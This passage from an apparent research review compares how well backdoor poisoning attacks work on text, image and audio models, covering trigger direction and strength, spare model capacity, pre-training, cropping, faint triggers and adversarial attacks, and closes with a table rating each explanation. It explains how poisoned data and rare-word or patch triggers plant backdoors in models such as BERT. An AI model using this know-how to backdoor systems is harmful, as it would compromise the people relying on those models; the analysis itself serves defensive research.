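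A numerical example shows how much the trigger's direction matters. In this example, C = α = 1, the poisoning rate is 10%, and the trigger has length 8 and is at right angles to the line between the two class averages. If clean data follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in the trigger's direction, a quarter of the trigger's length is two standard deviations. Then h is about 4.6% and the second term is 0.46, which guarantees very little. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the same trigger moves inputs to where clean data almost never appear. A quarter of its length is then four standard deviations, h is about 0.006%, and the second term is about 0.0006.

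The best trigger of a given length therefore points in the direction in which clean data vary least. For data that follow a bell curve in every direction, Wang and colleagues show that the squared length of the trigger has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training examples. If clean data don't vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any length in that direction succeeds. The count of the word "cf" is one such direction, because it is 0 in every clean text and 1 in every triggered one. The brightness of a pixel that is black in every clean picture is another.

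The theory supports the bag-of-words argument, but it doesn't predict that text is easier to attack than images. Wang and colleagues argue that high-dimensional data such as images often leave some directions unused, which would explain why people can miss successful image triggers.

The proofs assume two classes, the same shift for every input, and clean data that become steadily rarer further from the class average. They also assume that the model learns the poisoned data about as well as clean data. Inserting a word is a constant shift if the model receives word counts, but not if it receives the words in order, because the later words move by one place. Attacks that warp each picture or rewrite each sentence differently don't produce a constant shift either. The theory can be applied to the features inside a network instead of the raw input, so researchers could in principle measure text,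 image and sound triggers in those features, relative to the spread of clean data. That measurement would come closest to a fair comparison of trigger strength.

Wang and colleagues tested their predictions only on simulated data and images. With 100 simulated points and 20% poisoning, longer triggers caused fewer errors, and triggers at right angles to the line between the classes worked best. They also varied the brightness of a BadNets patch without changing its size. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, the success rate was 87% with a patch value of 15 on the scale from 0 to 255, and 99% with a value of 30.

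This twelve-point difference is more than twice the lead of text BadNets over image BadNets in BackdoorMBTI. A dull patch in the trigger file that BackdoorMBTI loads could therefore explain that entire lead, as well as the conflict between Yu and colleagues' image runs. Nobody has compared the trigger files behind those runs, but the brightness test shows that the effect can be large enough.

### Spare capacity and pre-training

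A model with only just enough flexibility for its ordinary task might have no room for a backdoor. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) formalize this idea as memorization capacity, the largest number of separate sets of unusual inputs that a model could label in any way while still classifying clean inputs correctly with probability 1. A backdoor is possible if the attacker's triggers can produce at least one such set, but no attack can meet their definition of success if the capacity is zero. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates these theorems, including the result that a capacity of k allows k backdoors with different triggers at once.

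If clean data vary in only s independent directions, a linear classifier with d features has a capacity of at least d − s. For example, a bag-of-words classifier with a vocabulary of 10,000 words has room for at least 50 backdoors if clean reviews use only 9,950 of those words. If clean data instead fill the whole space around a linear classifier's boundary, the capacity is zero, because any shift in the boundary changes the answer for some clean inputs.

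A more flexible model can have spare capacity even when clean data cover every part of the input space. Manoj and Blum's example is a classifier for numbers from 0 to 1 whose answer can switch only a limited number of times. Each exception takes two switches, one to change the answer and one to change it back. If the task needs one switch and the model can make nine, the model has spare capacity for at least (9 − 1)/2 = 4 exceptions.

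Their theorem also gives a sufficient number of poisoned examples for the attack, which depends on the model's flexibility and the attacker's desired success rate but not on the amount of clean data. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' later finding that language models needed a near-constant number of poisoned documents. The theorem allows that more flexible models may need more poison, whereas 250 documents were enough at every model size in those experiments. The two results don't conflict, since the theorem gives a sufficient number, not the smallest one.

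Manoj and Blum assume that there are two reasonably common classes, that some available model classifies every input correctly, and that the trigger doesn't change an input's true class. The learner picks a model with as few training errors as possible. The training method matters as well as the model's size. If the learner must also separate the two classes by the widest margin the clean data allow, it can no longer fit enough poisoned examples with short triggers, and the remaining training errors are a sign that something is wrong with the data.

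The theory concerns only whether a backdoor is possible, so it can't explain why one attack succeeds 95% of the time and another 99.8%. Successful attacks on both ResNet-18 and BERT show that each has enough capacity for a backdoor. Capacity does matter in practice below some size. The smallest speech model in Koffas and colleagues' work on dynamic backdoors, for example, couldn't learn the backdoor on 30 words. Above that minimum, a larger model isn't necessarily easier to attack, as Souly and colleagues' results show.

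The best evidence that the text model matters comes from *Hidden Killer*, where an attack using the same rare word as its trigger succeeded about six percentage points more often against BERT than against a BiLSTM. That difference is slightly larger than the one between text and image BadNets in BackdoorMBTI. But BERT is larger than the BiLSTM, has a different design and was pre-trained on a vast amount of text, so the comparison can't separate the effect of capacity from that of pre-training.

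Pre-training doesn't always help the attacker. In *BackdoorVLM*, the patch made the model describe the Mona Lisa much less reliably when the pre-trained image encoder stayed fixed than when the researchers trained the whole model. A pre-trained network may help if it already represents the trigger clearly or if training can adapt it. A fixed network that barely responds to the trigger hinders the attack. Researchers could separate these effects by poisoning BERT with its pre-trained weights and again with random ones, and doing the same with an image model.

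### Cropping the patch out of the picture

If developers randomly crop training images after the attacker has added the patch, some poisoned images lose it. The usual procedure for CIFAR-10 adds a four-pixel border to each image, cuts out a random 32×32 area and flips half of the crops from left to right.

The crop has 9×9 = 81 possible positions. For a 3×3 patch in the bottom right corner, 25 of them keep the whole patch, 24 keep part of it and 32 remove it. With 5,000 poisoned images, each pass through the data would contain about 1,540 whole patches, 1,480 partial ones and 1,980 images with a false label and no trigger. Flipping would also move half of the surviving patches to the left side, although the evaluator always tests the attack with the patch on the right.

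There is little evidence that this happened in BackdoorMBTI. The toolkit adds the patch to the images and saves them before training starts, so any later cropping would affect the patch. But the example in the toolkit's guide and the loading function in BackdoorMBTI's *Adding New Datasets* only convert the images to arrays of numbers, without cropping or flipping them. Yu and colleagues may have used different code for their published results.

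The results are ambiguous. SSBA and WaNet alter the whole image, so cropping leaves most of the trigger in place, and both had a higher ASR than the BadNets patch. But BPP also alters the whole image, and it had the lowest ASR.

The general idea that altering images can disrupt a trigger is better supported. Manoj and Blum, as well as Wang and colleagues, mention defences that augment the training data, and Yu and colleagues cite two defences that transform images, ShrinkPad and DeepSweep. Researchers could easily measure how much ordinary cropping lowers the ASR of BadNets by training the same model on the same poisoned images with and without cropping. Even a large effect would explain only the results for image patches, not why the text results were weak in the 2023 experiments.

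### Faint patterns and readable words

Three of the four image attacks in BackdoorMBTI try to hide the trigger from people, while three of the four text attacks insert readable words. Attackers often accept a weaker attack to make the trigger less noticeable, so the image attacks may have been at a disadvantage. The loss of strength can be large, as Chen and colleagues found when they varied the strength of Blend at test time.

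In BackdoorMBTI, hidden image triggers weren't generally weaker than visible ones. Two hidden triggers, SSBA and WaNet, beat the visible BadNets patch, and only BPP did worse. But among the text attacks, the least noticeable one, SYNBKD, had the lowest ASR.

Whether people notice a trigger is a poor guide to whether a model responds to it, as the zero-width characters in *BadNL* showed. In the theory of Wang and colleagues, a tiny change is enough if clean data never vary in the direction of that change. They also found that three attacks on CIFAR-10 that are less visible than BadNets, including WaNet, caused larger changes than BadNets in the directions where clean pictures vary least, relative to the normal variation in those pictures. This supports the idea that the model responds to how unusual the change is, which people can't judge by eye.

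Matching triggers by how easily people notice them would therefore show how well an attack works in each modality when it must be equally hard to notice, but not whether the models themselves are equally vulnerable to equally strong triggers.

### Are text models simply easier to fool?

High success rates for text backdoors might mean that language models are fragile in general. Adversarial examples can help test this because they involve no poisoning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models*, attacked models such as ImageBind, which represent pictures, text and sound as vectors in one shared space. The attacker changes an input slightly so that the model matches it with the wrong item in another modality.

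In the retrieval task, the attack succeeds if the altered item is the top search result for the attacker's target. The table compares an existing method with the new one Zhang and colleagues propose. The ranges for images cover three models.

| Altered input | Dataset | ASR, existing method (%) | ASR, new method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | MSCOCO | 9.6 to 29.4 | 30.7 to 87.1 |
| Text | MSCOCO | 10.7 | 24.3 |
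| Images | XmediaNet | 56.8 to 85.8 | 85.1 to 96.8 |
| Audio | XmediaNet | 0.3 | 65.3 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that text attacks are weaker than image attacks and that audio attacks are about as effective as image attacks. Text attacks were weaker with the new method, but with the existing method their results fell within the range for images. Audio attacks were about as effective in classification, where, with the new method, altered audio succeeded every time and altered images succeeded 98.8% to 100% of the time. In retrieval, audio attacks were clearly less effective than image attacks.

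The limits on the attacker's changes also differed by modality. The attacker could alter every pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255, every audio value by up to 0.01, and up to 10% of the tokens in a text. It is unclear whether these limits are equally strict, so the ranking of the three modalities is as uncertain here as it is for backdoors.

Still, the results don't suggest that text models are easier to fool in general. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness of adversarial attacks on text to the limited changes an attacker can make. In an image, an attacker can combine thousands of tiny pixel changes that each push the model slightly towards the wrong answer, but the 10% limit allows only two replacements in a 20-token sentence. Having few possible changes matters much less in a backdoor attack, because the attacker can pick almost any word in advance and rely on poisoned training data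 to make it effective. Discrete words may therefore make adversarial attacks harder while leaving backdoor attacks unaffected, or even helping them.

### Tested and untested parts of each explanation

The last column rates how well each explanation accounts for differences between modalities, which is a harder test than explaining results within a single modality.

| Explanation | What experiments have tested | What remains conjecture | Support |
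|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data never contain the trigger | Rare words and grammar usually beat common ones in text | That rare words are easier to learn than equally rare image patterns | Weak to moderate |
| Averaging weakens triggers in long texts | ASR rose with the number of trigger words in an averaging model | That averaging caused the low text results of 2023 | Moderate for those results |
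| The trigger takes up more of the input | Larger triggers often work better within one modality | That equal shares are comparable across modalities | Weak |
| The trigger is stronger relative to the variation in clean data | Brighter patches worked better on images | That text triggers are stronger by this measure | Moderate for images, untested across modalities |
| The text model is larger or pre-trained | BERT was easier to attack than a BiLSTM on the same text | Whether size, design or pre-training caused the difference | Moderate |
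| Cropping damages image patches | Some defences transform images to disrupt triggers | That cropping took place in BackdoorMBTI | Weak |
| Image triggers are fainter than text triggers | Weaker Blend patterns had a lower ASR | That hiding triggers lowered the image results in BackdoorMBTI | Weak, with two of three hidden image attacks against it |
| Text models are easier to fool in general | Adversarial attacks on text were no stronger than those on images | Whether equally generous limits would change the ranking | None so far |
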